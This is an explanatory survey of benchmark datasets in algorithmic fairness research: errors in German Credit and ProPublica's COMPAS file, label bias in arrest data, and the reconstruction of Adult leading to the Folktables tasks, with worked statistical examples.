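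That was also the median for a task in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on how the statistical model was specified. Fairness research may have followed the general trend, but the totals from Fabris and colleagues and from Hort and colleagues cannot show whether it did, because both pool all years.

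The same formula gives a coefficient of about 0.83 for Hort and colleagues' counts, well above the median of 0.60. The comparison is rough because Koch and colleagues measured one year at a time and left out datasets that only their creators had used. But dropping all 48 datasets with a single usage from Hort and colleagues' list lowers the coefficient only to 0.78. Koch and colleagues also found large differences between tasks, so some other fields are probably just as concentrated. Research on bias mitigation thus seems to be a strong case of machine learning's general tendency to rely on a few datasets.

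Borrowing datasets made for another purpose is also common. In half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data from a different task, and in computer vision the corresponding figure was 71.9%. Yet in more than half of the tasks, most of the distinct datasets in use had been made for that task. Researchers created suitable data but used it less than borrowed data, much as Fabris and colleagues found in fairness research. *Tackling Documentation Debt* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), the shorter conference version of their survey, compares its long list of rarely used datasets with what Koch and colleagues found in computer vision.

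The causes of concentration may differ, though. Koch and colleagues found that twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of all usages. They point out that large datasets are expensive to make and may require records that only a few companies or universities hold. This explanation does not fit Adult, COMPAS and German Credit very well, since they are small and came from a computer company, a newsroom and a bank.

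Koch and colleagues also argue that some concentration is healthy, because researchers need time with a benchmark to learn whether it measures anything useful and to agree on what counts as progress. Fairness research got less of this benefit because it had no agreed measure for ranking methods.

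## Errors found in German Credit and COMPAS, 2019 to 2021

In 2019, Ulrike Grömping, a statistician at Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, showed that the code table for German Credit, which had been public for 25 years, was wrong. In separate work that year, Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, found that ProPublica had wrongly kept almost a thousand people in its main COMPAS file, released three years earlier. In 2021, Bao and colleagues argued that even error-free COMPAS records would be a poor test of fairness, because arrests are a distorted measure of crime.

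### A wrong code table

German Credit stores most of its answers as codes, and a separate table explains what each code means. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) reports that Grömping corrected 11 of the 20 features. For six, including savings, housing and credit history, the old table attached the wrong descriptions to the codes. For a seventh, which combines sex with marital status, Grömping merged two descriptions into one. The other four look like ordinary numbers, but each number is a code for a range. For example, a 4 in the column for years at the current address stands for a range of years, not four years.

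The most conspicuous error concerned foreign workers. The old table had the two codes reversed, so it showed 96.3% of the borrowers as foreign workers when the true figure is 3.7%. Fabris and colleagues note that this does not change any numerical result, since models use only the codes, not their meanings. It does mislead anyone who explores the data or tries to explain a model's decisions. The file also contains only 37 foreign workers, which is a problem for any study of discrimination against them. A test set with 30% of the rows would include about 11, so changing the prediction for one person would move the group's selection rate by nine percentage points.

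The UCI Machine Learning Repository released the corrected version, South German Credit, on 28 November 2019. It has the same 1,000 loans, with a new code table and a short program that reads the file correctly. UCI published an update in 2020, which is the source cited in *South German Credit Data*, a help page for the programming language R.

The original loan amounts cannot be recovered because someone put them through an unknown formula. The formula preserves their order, so researchers can tell which of two loans was larger but not how large either was. Even in the corrected table, 46% of the borrowers who owned real estate in Szepannek and Lübke's training data had bad loans, against 21% of those with no known property. Szepannek and Lübke could think of no business reason for this and left the feature out of their model. Perhaps the bank's clerks were less careful with applicants who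 owned a house, but researchers cannot check this because the file leaves out rejected applicants.

### What papers measure when they extract sex

The old table assigned every code in the combined sex and marital status column to either men or women, so researchers could apparently recover each borrower's sex. The corrected table shows that code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single. Researchers cannot reliably determine the sex of borrowers with that code from the file.

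*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, a paper from 2022, extracted sex from the old version, and its counts show what the mistake does.

| | Group labelled "women" | Group labelled "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 310 | 690 |
| Bad loans | 109 | 191 |
| Share of bad loans | 35.2% | 27.7% |
| Members by the old table | Women | Men |
| Members by the corrected table | Women who are not single, and single men | Single women, and men who are not single |

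The first group's share of bad loans is 1.27 times the second's. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019), which appeared a few months before the correction, reported the same ratio as a difference between the sexes, with women 27% more likely than men to have a bad credit rating. The data cannot support that claim. Nobody knows how many of the 310 people in the first group are men, and if most of them are, the gap mainly reflects single men's worse record of paying on time. A mitigation method meant to protect women would then mostly help single men, partly at the expense of single women.

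Researchers continued to use sex as a protected attribute in German Credit after the corrected release. Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that do this. In their survey of fairness datasets, Le Quy and colleagues split the combined column into sex and marital status. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) also uses sex as a protected attribute, more than two years after the corrected release.

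*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) also extracts sex from the old file, grouping the codes into male and female "following prior work". That phrase suggests why the error survives. Researchers who copy an earlier paper's data preparation have little reason to reread the documentation, and later researchers may then copy theirs.

### Far more bad loans than the bank had

In German Credit, 30% of the approved loans are bad, whereas Szepannek and Lübke report that the original sources give a share of around 5%. Including extra bad loans is a sensible way to give an algorithm enough of them to learn from, but it greatly changes some measures.

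Suppose a model correctly flags 70% of bad loans and wrongly flags 20% of good ones. Among 1,000 loans with the file's proportions, it correctly flags 210 and wrongly flags 140, so 60% of its flags are right. If only 5% of the loans are bad, the same model correctly flags 35 and wrongly flags 190, so 16% of its flags are right. The true and false positive rates are the same in both cases, so this kind of sampling doesn't change the equalized odds difference, as long as the good loans and the bad loans were each sampled at random.

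A perfect model would flag 35.2% of the first group in the table above and 27.7% of the second, a demographic parity difference of 7.5 percentage points. Reweighting the loans so that 5% are bad lowers these shares to about 6.2% and 4.5%, and the difference to about 1.7 points. Most of the disparity that a method is supposed to remove by this measure therefore comes from the way the sample was drawn.

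### The missing cutoff in COMPAS

ProPublica's main file has a similar surplus of people who were arrested again, but there it was an accident. For *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein checked the file simply by plotting how many defendants COMPAS had assessed each week.

ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so following someone for two years required a COMPAS assessment no later than 1 April 2014. The journalists applied this limit only to people with no new arrest, dropping those they had not observed for two years outside jail and prison. They kept anyone arrested again within two years, whatever the assessment date. As a result, the file includes 998 people assessed between April and December 2014, all of whom were arrested again within two years, but omits comparable people assessed in those months who were not.

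Barenstein's correction removes the 998 rows and leaves the others unchanged. The table compares the results, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a flag, as ProPublica did.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Defendants with a new arrest within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Re-arrest rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 52% |
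| Share of low scores that are right | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Share of re-arrested people with a low score | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no new arrest, because it removes none of them. The share of re-arrested people with a low score hardly changed, because the tool had flagged 62% of the 998 people the correction removes and 63% of the others who were arrested again.

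After the correction, the false positive rate is still nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so ProPublica's main finding holds. The overall re-arrest rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The correction affects Northpointe's defence more, which was that flagged defendants in both groups were re-arrested at about the same rate. In ProPublica's file, those rates were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The corrected rates are 55% and 49%, so the gap grows from four points to six. Northpointe used ProPublica's data for its reply and did not notice the error either.

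Barenstein also estimated the two-year re-arrest rate for all 10,331 defendants using survival analysis, which can include people observed for less than two years. The estimate was 34%, which supports the correction because it is closer to the 37% in the corrected file than to the 46% in ProPublica's two-year file. The corrected rate may still be slightly too high, because people who spent time in jail and had no new arrest needed a longer observation period to be included, and the simple cutoff does not fully allow for that.

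The file also has smaller defects. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the assessment date, so everyone appears older than they were when COMPAS scored them. It also dropped the last 756 people on its list for no apparent reason. When it checked 400 random cases, it found that it had matched 3.75% of them to the wrong criminal record. Barenstein did not correct these problems and thought the cutoff error might have limited practical importance. That is a fair judgment for ProPublica's argument about error rates, but less so for papers that train new models on the file, because those models learn from the inflated re-arrest rate.

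### Arrests in place of offences

Corrections of this kind cannot address the main objection of Bao and colleagues. Researchers who run a benchmark experiment treat its features, protected attribute and target as accurate measurements of a stable population. Bao and colleagues argue that in criminal justice data, all of these are distorted, often differently for different groups.

The target variable in the COMPAS dataset records new arrests, but police do not patrol every neighbourhood equally or arrest everyone who commits a crime. Some researchers have used violent crime instead, assuming that police respond to it more evenly. But Bao and colleagues cite Fogliato and colleagues (2021), who found that the likelihood of arrest varies with race even for violent offences. The two-year window is also a poor match for a pretrial risk score, which is meant to cover the time until the case closes,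 because ProPublica's target includes arrests after that.

The same distortion affects the features, since many summarise earlier arrests. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three past arrests were little indication of how dangerous a Black man was, because police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, but three arrests suggested that a white man was really dangerous.

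Race is hard to measure. In one study that Bao and colleagues discuss, police officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had recorded as Black. COMPAS also has no category for Pacific Islanders and lists Hispanic as a race, whereas US statistics classify it as an ethnicity that people of any race may have.

Finally, people in jail have little opportunity to be arrested, so researchers can learn whether a defendant would have been arrested again only if a judge released that defendant. If judges detain one group more readily, the released defendants represent that group less well. ProPublica tried to allow for time in custody, but Bao and colleagues found it difficult to tell exactly how, and the file does not clearly show whom judges released before trial.

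#### Equal on paper, unequal in fact

Fabris and colleagues point out that bias in the recorded arrests affects both the training set and the test set, so a model can achieve equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) on those records but not in reality.

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, and 40 people in each group reoffend. Police arrest 30 of the 40 in group A, 20 of the 40 in group B, and nobody else. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the reoffenders who are arrested, 40% of the reoffenders who are not arrested, and 20% of the people who don't reoffend.

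| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested offenders, and how many the model flags | 30, of whom 24 | 20, of whom 16 |
| Offenders who escape arrest, and how many it flags | 10, of whom 4 | 20, of whom 8 |
| People who commit no crime, and how many it flags | 60, of whom 12 | 60, of whom 12 |
| True positive rate measured by arrests | 24/30 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| True positive rate measured by crimes | 28/40 = 70% | 24/40 = 60% |
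| False positive rate measured by arrests | 16/70 ≈ 23% | 20/80 = 25% |
| False positive rate measured by crimes | 12/60 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |

The equalized odds difference is about 0.02 when measured by arrests, which most papers would call a success, but 0.10 when measured by crimes. The model is worse at identifying offenders in group B because more of them escape arrest, and it tends to miss offenders who do.

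If the model flagged arrested and unarrested offenders equally often, its true positive rate would be the same whether measured by arrests or by crimes, however unevenly the police made arrests. COMPAS probably flags arrested offenders more often, because its features include past arrests, and someone whom police watch closely will tend to have more arrests both before and after the assessment. The size of the resulting error cannot be calculated from the dataset, which does not record crimes that led to no arrest.

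### Which faults spoil a comparison of methods

Most papers use these datasets to show that one method does better than another, and several of the errors are harmless for that purpose. The column that researchers mistake for sex still divides the borrowers into two groups with different base rates, so a method that shrinks the gap between them still works as intended. The same is true of the reversed codes for foreign workers. These errors invalidate a paper's claims about women or immigrants, but not its ranking of two methods that treat the columns as numbers.

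Causal fairness methods cannot be properly tested on German Credit, even as a technical exercise. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, requires that a decision would have been the same if the applicant had been a man instead of a woman. To check this, researchers need a diagram of how sex influences a person's job, savings and other attributes. They cannot draw a sensible one for German Credit because the column that records sex groups single men with married women.

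The surplus of bad loans and new arrests has a more limited effect, because it is the same for all methods and leaves equalized odds largely unchanged. However, a ranking of methods by demographic parity, or by the share of flags that are correct, holds only for a population with the same inflated base rate. In COMPAS, the assessment date also leaks the outcome. Everyone in the file with a date after 1 April 2014 was arrested again, so a model that has the date among its features can predict those 998 cases perfectly from the date alone. Fabris and colleagues list this leak among the reasons why ProPublica's usual filters are not enough. They also warn that researchers have no standard procedure beyond those filters, which makes it hard to compare results between papers.

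Label bias is more serious, because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model differs from the one in the example only in group B, where it flags 18 of the 20 arrested offenders and 10 of the 20 who escape arrest. It identifies 70% of the actual offenders in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Measured by arrests, however, its true positive rates are 80% in group A and 90% in group B, so a benchmark would rank it below the first model, which is actually less fair. Bao and colleagues cite experiments in which enforcing fairness on labels with this kind of error made models less accurate and less fair when judged by the true labels.

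*Beyond Incompatibility* presents its COMPAS results purely as a technical comparison. This is consistent with these objections, but it means the results show only how two algorithms behave on one dataset. Most readers of a fairness paper want to know which method would treat people more fairly, and label bias directly undermines the answer to that question.

The remaining objections mostly limit what researchers can claim about banks and courts. German Credit cannot show how a model would treat applicants the clerks rejected, and COMPAS provides little information about defendants in jail. Bao and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that judges depart from a risk tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Researchers can still use the datasets to find out which of two methods produces the smaller gap on the test set.

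### Simulations and better documentation

Szepannek and Lübke ran the kind of simulation that Bao and colleagues recommend to researchers who do not study courts. They used the corrected German data, removed the column that combines sex with marital status, and invented a gender variable. At first they labelled everyone with a healthy bank balance a woman and everyone else a man. They then swapped the gender of more and more people at random, which weakened the link between gender and bank balance.

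They compared an ordinary credit scorecard with one from which they had removed the part of the bank-balance feature that gender explained. To measure unfairness, they used an index based on the acceptance rates of the two groups, *p₁* and *p₀*:

$$\text{index} = (p_1 - p_0)\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (p_0 - p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

The index is zero when the rates are equal, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a problem. With a moderate link between gender and bank balance, the ordinary scorecard reached 0.32 even though it never used gender, while the adjusted one scored 0.04. The adjustment did not reduce predictive power in this case. The Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, was 0.554 for the ordinary scorecard and 0.560 for the adjusted one. The coefficient fell to 0.491 when bank balance depended entirely on gender.

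Szepannek and Lübke created the gender variable, so they knew exactly how it affected the data, which nobody knows for the real column. But even with the corrected codes, their results depend on a test set of 300 loans. The 95% confidence interval for the ordinary scorecard's Gini coefficient runs from 0.437 to 0.667, so the small differences between the models mean little.

Bao and colleagues discuss ways for researchers who study courts to deal with label bias. One is sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the results under different assumptions about how many crimes go unrecorded in each group. This shows how much bias it would take to overturn a conclusion, but not how much bias there is. Criminologists and psychologists also ask people about their own offences, which gives a more accurate picture of violence and crime than arrests alone. This requires interviews, so it doesn't help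 researchers who want a ready-made dataset.

Bao and colleagues and Fabris and colleagues both call for better documentation. They favour datasheets, which describe in a standard form why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Fabris and colleagues wrote datasheets for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Risk assessment researchers already have a list of 50 items to report in every paper on how well a risk assessment tool predicts.

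Documentation works only if people read it. The corrected code table for German Credit has been free to download since 2019, from the same website as the old file, but researchers were still extracting sex from the data in 2026. Bao and colleagues want conferences and reviewers to enforce rules on how papers use and document criminal justice data. With a similar rule for German Credit, a reviewer could catch the error by asking where the sex column came from.

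## The rebuilding of Adult and the release of Folktables, 2021

Adult's main weakness came from a deliberate choice by Becker and Kohavi, who reduced income to a yes-or-no target at $50,000. The problems Grömping and Barenstein found, by contrast, were data preparation errors. The UCI file leaves out the dollar amounts, so researchers could not check how much their results depended on the cutoff until Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data to the original survey. They also released Folktables, a software package that turns a newer and much larger US survey into prediction tasks for fairness research.

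In 2021, Ding and colleagues found more than 300 fairness papers on Google Scholar that had used Adult. The earliest they knew of was by Calders and colleagues in 2009. Zemel and colleagues made the dataset more popular in 2013, when they tested "learning fair representations" (LFR) on it. LFR is a pre-processing method that re-encodes the features to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, while keeping as much of the original information as possible. Researchers still commonly compare new methods with LFR, as Ding and colleagues did in their experiments.

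### Tracing Adult to its source

UCI gives Adult's source only as the "1994 Census database", but the Census Bureau publishes several data products. The notes to a larger, closely related dataset that Kohavi also helped create led Ding and colleagues to the Annual Social and Economic Supplement, a set of extra questions that Current Population Survey interviewers ask once a year. They took the 1994 supplement from IPUMS, a service that republishes census and survey data in a consistent format. The supplement has more than 400 variables, and Adult's notes do not name the ones Becker used.

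They therefore identified the columns one at a time. For each column in Adult, they searched IPUMS by keyword for candidate variables and used the survey's documentation to translate its codes into Adult's. They accepted a variable only if every row of Adult had a counterpart in the survey data that matched it exactly on that variable and on all those already accepted. The test became stricter with each column, so a wrong variable was unlikely to pass.

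Thirteen of Adult's 15 columns, counting the target, matched the rebuilt version exactly. The column for country of origin matched once Russia and Guyana were treated as unknown. "Retiring Adult" reports no exact match for the remaining column, "fnlwgt", a weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make the sample represent the US population. Adult includes this weight among its 14 features, although the weight does not describe the person.

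Becker used the weight to select rows, and Ding and colleagues could not repeat that step. This probably explains why their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and Adult has 48,842, a difference of 1.4%. The many exact matches leave little doubt that they found the right source. They cannot tell which 689 rows are extra, but that hardly matters for their main purpose, since the reconstruction includes everyone's income in dollars.

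### What the $50,000 cutoff does

Adult's cutoff of $50,000 was nearly twice the 1994 median income of $26,000. About 24% of all people earned more than the cutoff, compared with 12% of Black people and 11% of women.

A rule that predicts a low income for everyone would therefore be right for 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. The logistic regression that Barocas and colleagues also describe is nine percentage points more accurate than this rule overall. For Black people and for women it is only three to four points more accurate, so its high accuracy for them comes mostly from the income cutoff.

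Ding and colleagues then moved the cutoff in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each step they trained gradient boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They also applied three mitigation methods to the model, each set to achieve demographic parity: LFR, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method, and an in-processing method by Agarwal and colleagues that trains a series of models on reweighted data and combines them.

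The model's accuracy and fairness gaps both changed substantially with the income cutoff. The mitigation methods lost significantly more accuracy in reaching demographic parity near $25,000 than near $50,000. With the in-processing method, the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose steadily as the cutoff rose, even though the method was set to equalize selection rates. Results were similar when the researchers aimed for equal true positive rates instead.

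#### Why a high cutoff makes fairness look cheap

Part of the effect follows from arithmetic. When base rates differ, even a perfect model has to start making mistakes to give two groups the same selection rate. If the smaller group makes up a share *s* of the data, and the base rates are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, then:

$$\text{smallest loss of accuracy} = s \times |p_A - p_B|$$

The loss therefore depends on the difference between the base rates, which shrinks when hardly anyone in either group passes the cutoff. In the made-up example below, two groups of equal size have incomes that follow the same bell curve, except that group B's is 0.6 standard deviations lower.

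| | Cutoff at the median | Cutoff as high as Adult's | Very high cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone above it | 50% | 24% | 5% |
| Share of group A | 62% | 33% | 7% |
| Share of group B | 38% | 15% | 2% |
| Difference in percentage points | 24 | 18 | 5 |
| Group A's share divided by group B's | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Smallest loss of accuracy | 12% | 9% | 3% |

As the income cutoff rises, Group B's relative disadvantage grows, but the demographic parity difference of a perfect model falls, and so does the accuracy lost by removing it. A paper that tests a method only at a high cutoff can thus report a smaller disparity and a smaller loss of accuracy than it would near the median. Ding and colleagues conclude that in many cases, the $50,000 cutoff "understates and misrepresents the broader picture".

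Imperfect models usually strengthen the effect. A model normally predicts a high income only when it estimates the probability at above one half, and few people reach that level when three-quarters of those in the data earn less than the cutoff. Because the model selects so few people, equalizing selection rates across groups changes few predictions and reduces accuracy only slightly.

High cutoffs also make true positive rates harder to measure, because researchers calculate them only from people who earn more than the cutoff. With 500 such people in a group's test data, a true positive rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about four points. With 50 people, the margin is about 14 points, which is larger than many of the gaps that researchers claim to close. At the highest cutoffs they tested, Ding and colleagues could no longer meaningfully compare how well the methods equalised these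 rates.

The result for LFR is weaker because the researchers tuned its settings at the $50,000 cutoff, and it might have done better at other cutoffs with new settings. The post-processing method mainly needs the model's scores and each person's group, so tuning is unlikely to explain why its loss of accuracy changed too.

### Adult's other faults

Fabris and colleagues report that about 7% of Adult's rows have missing values, which they attribute to coding problems or to people not remembering the answer. Researchers have to drop these rows or fill in the missing values. The reconstruction also has incomplete rows. The training and test sets in the cutoff experiment total 45,849 rows, about 7% fewer than the full reconstruction, probably because the researchers dropped the incomplete ones.

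The money columns are also inexact. The Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 to keep people with the largest gains from being identified. Respondents in household surveys tend to understate their income, so someone who earned slightly more than $50,000 can be recorded as below the cutoff. The race column has a single category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, whom US statistics now count separately.

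Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived and see little social use in it. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, add that the target is unrelated to any question the census is meant to answer. The prediction in German Credit at least corresponds to a lender's decision, but nobody grants or refuses anything based on the prediction in Adult, so it is unclear who would benefit if a model selected more women.

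The original survey has strengths, however. The respondents had agreed to take part, and the Census Bureau designed the sample to represent the US population and documented nearly every variable. Ding and colleagues therefore kept the Census Bureau as their source and looked for a larger survey.

### Five tasks from a larger survey

Folktables uses data from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year, while the Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month. Federal law requires people to answer the ACS, which keeps response rates high. To protect respondents' privacy, the Census Bureau publishes the answers of only a subset of them and gives only their approximate locations.

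Folktables downloads these files and converts them into prediction tasks. Its page on the package index piwheels lists versions from August 2021 and February 2023. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says the name is a new word for tables about individual people, meant to stress that data can shape the stories told about a population.

The package comes with five main tasks. The row counts below are for the whole country in 2018.

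| Task | What the model predicts | Who is included | Features | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | People over 16 who earn at least $100 a year and usually work at least one hour a week | 10 | 1,664,500 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | People under 65 with an income below $30,000 | 19 | 1,138,289 |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | People aged 18 to 35 | 21 | 620,937 |
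| ACSEmployment | Being employed | People aged 16 to 90 | 17 | 3,236,107 |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Employed people over 16 | 16 | 1,466,648 |

The filters for ACSIncome closely follow Adult's, and Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 cutoff so that researchers could use the task in place of Adult. ACSPublicCoverage focuses on people with low incomes who are too young for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. More than 90% of the general population stays at the same address from one year to the next, so ACSMobility includes only young adults, who move more often. The cutoff in ACSTravelTime is 20 minutes, the national median commute time.

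All five tasks include age, race and sex. Researchers can run each one on any of the 50 states or Puerto Rico, for any year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. They can also use other years, as *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) did with data from 2020.

The row counts come from a January 2022 revision of the paper. The conference version by Ding and colleagues gives 1,599,229 rows for ACSIncome and only 2,320,013 for ACSEmployment, but reports the same accuracy figures. Later papers have copied both sets of counts. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) repeats the revised ones, whereas Narla counts 1,589,032 rows in a national sample for the income task. Results labelled "ACSIncome" therefore do not always come from the same rows.

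The tasks also differ greatly in how much a model can learn from them:

| Task | Always predicting the commoner outcome | Logistic regression | Gradient boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

On ACSMobility, logistic regression does 0.1 percentage points better than a rule that ignores the features. A model this close to a constant prediction probably selects nearly everyone in every group, which leaves a mitigation method little to correct. Le Quy and colleagues had the same problem with some of the older datasets. ACSIncome and ACSEmployment are better tests in this respect.

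Users can also define their own tasks, but this requires some care. Narla, for example, left out the ratio of family income to the poverty line when predicting income, because that ratio is itself calculated from income.

### How mitigation methods fared across states

Ding and colleagues applied the same three mitigation methods to ACSIncome in individual states, comparing selection rates for white and Black people. LFR reduced the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others, such as Hawaii. Post-processing lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Results on the other four tasks also varied by state, and in some cases a method had essentially no effect.

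The loss of accuracy may differ between states because, under the formula for the smallest possible loss, it depends on each group's share of the data. Suppose the groups' base rates differ by 20 percentage points. If Black people make up 1% of a state's data, a perfect model loses 0.2% of its accuracy when it equalises the selection rates. If they make up 25%, it loses 5%. The results of testing a method in one state may therefore mostly reflect the makeup of that state's population.

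The researchers also had to decide whether to apply a method once to the whole country or separately in each state. The next table compares the two approaches. The gap is the selection rate for white people minus the rate for Black people.

| | One national model: accuracy | One national model: gap | Separate state models: accuracy | Separate state models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 81.7% | 17.7% | 82.8% | 16.9% |
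| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6% | 79.4% | 14.0% |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.3% | 80.2% | −0.6% |

Separate models are about one percentage point more accurate in every row. With post-processing, the national gap stays close to zero either way. Equal rates within each state do not guarantee this, because the groups are distributed differently across states. Ding and colleagues note that researchers rarely acknowledge this choice and have little guidance on how to make it.

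The table also shows poor results for LFR. In the national model, it lost three percentage points of accuracy while reducing the gap by about one point, whereas post-processing lost two and a half points and removed almost the entire gap. The researchers had taken LFR's settings from a tutorial on Adult, so this may be an unfair test of the method, but it is a reason to be cautious about reusing settings chosen for Adult.

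### Training in one state and testing in another

Ding and colleagues trained a model on data from one state (California, Texas, Indiana or New York) and tested it on data from the other 49. Accuracy and the gap in selection rates both varied substantially, and either could go up or down. A model adjusted by post-processing to satisfy demographic parity in the training state often failed to satisfy it in other states.

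Post-processing sets a cutoff score for each group from the scores in its training data. In a state where the groups' jobs, ages or levels of education differ from those in the training data, the same cutoffs select a different share of each group, which is a serious problem for using the method in practice.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024), which uses New York for training and South Dakota for testing, cites earlier work showing that the states differ both in their residents' characteristics and in the chance that people with the same characteristics earn more than $50,000. A researcher could partly correct for the first difference by reweighting the New Yorkers to resemble South Dakotans, but correcting for the second would require income data from South Dakota.

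Experiments on Adult could not have revealed any of this, because its columns do not record which state a person lives in.

### Change over time

The results over time were more reassuring. The researchers trained models on national ACSIncome data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates stayed almost constant, with or without mitigation, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still did so in 2018.

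*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) offers a partial explanation. In the same survey, the outcome was far more likely than any of the features to have changed within a state between 2014 and 2018. A trained model's selection rates depend only on the features, so they stay the same if the features do. Its accuracy also depends on the outcomes, and as wages rise, more people pass a fixed cutoff of $50,000. The explanation is incomplete because the gap in true positive rates, which also depends on outcomes, was stable too. The test also covers only four years without a recession.

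### More data did not close the gap

Ding and colleagues compared gradient boosted trees on their reconstruction of the 1994 Adult data with the same kind of model on ACSIncome to test whether a larger and more recent dataset would by itself lead to fairer models.

| | Reconstructed Adult, 1994 | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
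| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The gap was three points larger with 32 times as much data. This does not show that discrimination had increased, because the two surveys have different features and $50,000 was a much less exceptional income in 2018, when about 37% of the people in ACSIncome earned more. The cutoff experiment suggests that the second difference alone could change the gap. The table does support the researchers' more cautious claim that additional data does not necessarily help.

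They contrast this with face recognition, where IBM reported a tenfold reduction in errors for dark-skinned women after retraining a model on more diverse photographs. A photograph normally contains enough information to give the right answer, so enough good examples can bring the errors close to zero in every group. Ten facts about a person's life do not determine their income, so even the best possible model will misjudge some people. If base rates differ between groups, these errors generally fall unevenly on them, and someone has to decide how to distribute the errors.

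The same idea led Ding and colleagues to conjecture that well-tuned tree models are probably already close to the best achievable accuracy on these tasks. If so, an earlier theorem implies that no method can beat taking the best unrestricted model and adjusting each group's cutoff score. That would make most mitigation methods in the literature unnecessary for this kind of data. Moritz Hardt, who had helped invent this adjustment, also co-wrote *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), which compared methods on all five tasks.

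### How well Folktables replaces Adult

Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset*, a page in the toolkit's user guide, describes the new data as intended to replace Adult. Ding and colleagues have the more modest hope of at least reducing the overreliance on Adult. They recommend their data for comparing methods and studying how well a method transfers, but not for measuring inequality in the United States. They also warn that some groups have very few members in some states, and that testing a method on so few people can make it look as if fairness has been dealt with when it hasn't.

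Folktables solves several of Adult's problems. The data was only three years old at release, and users can add newer surveys. ACSIncome has about 34 times as many rows as Adult. Its race column has nine categories and separates Asians from Pacific Islanders. But income is still self-reported, and the Census Bureau caps the highest values and fills in some missing answers.

#### The cutoff is adjustable, but the default is familiar

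Users of Folktables can change the income cutoff with a short instruction. Fairlearn, which has included ACSIncome since version 0.8.0, supplies income as a number and leaves the cutoff to the user. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) sets it at $56,000, which it gives as the median income. But the default in Folktables is still $50,000, chosen for continuity with Adult, so researchers who accept it are leaving the choice of cutoff to someone else, as they did with Adult.

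Researchers who can adjust the income cutoff must still decide whom to include in the data. Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022), in *Smallset Timelines*, tested the effect of this choice with 2015 data from California, Connecticut and Utah. The standard filters exclude people who do not work or who reported almost no income. Lucchesi and colleagues argued that a model can reasonably make predictions about these people too, and dropped both filters. In the California data, 43.8% of women had incomes above $36,000 with the standard filters, compared with 29.4% without them.

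They then trained a logistic regression under four combinations of filters and cutoffs. The gap in selection rates between men and women differed significantly among the four in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah. In Utah, the gap in true positive rates under the standard settings differed significantly from the gap under the other three combinations. Researchers who use Folktables therefore need to report the state, filters and cutoff as well as the name of the task.

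#### One country and one survey

All the data in Folktables comes from the United States, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Folktables therefore reinforces the field's existing reliance on data about Americans. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) cites the restriction to US data as its reason for adding other datasets to its experiments.

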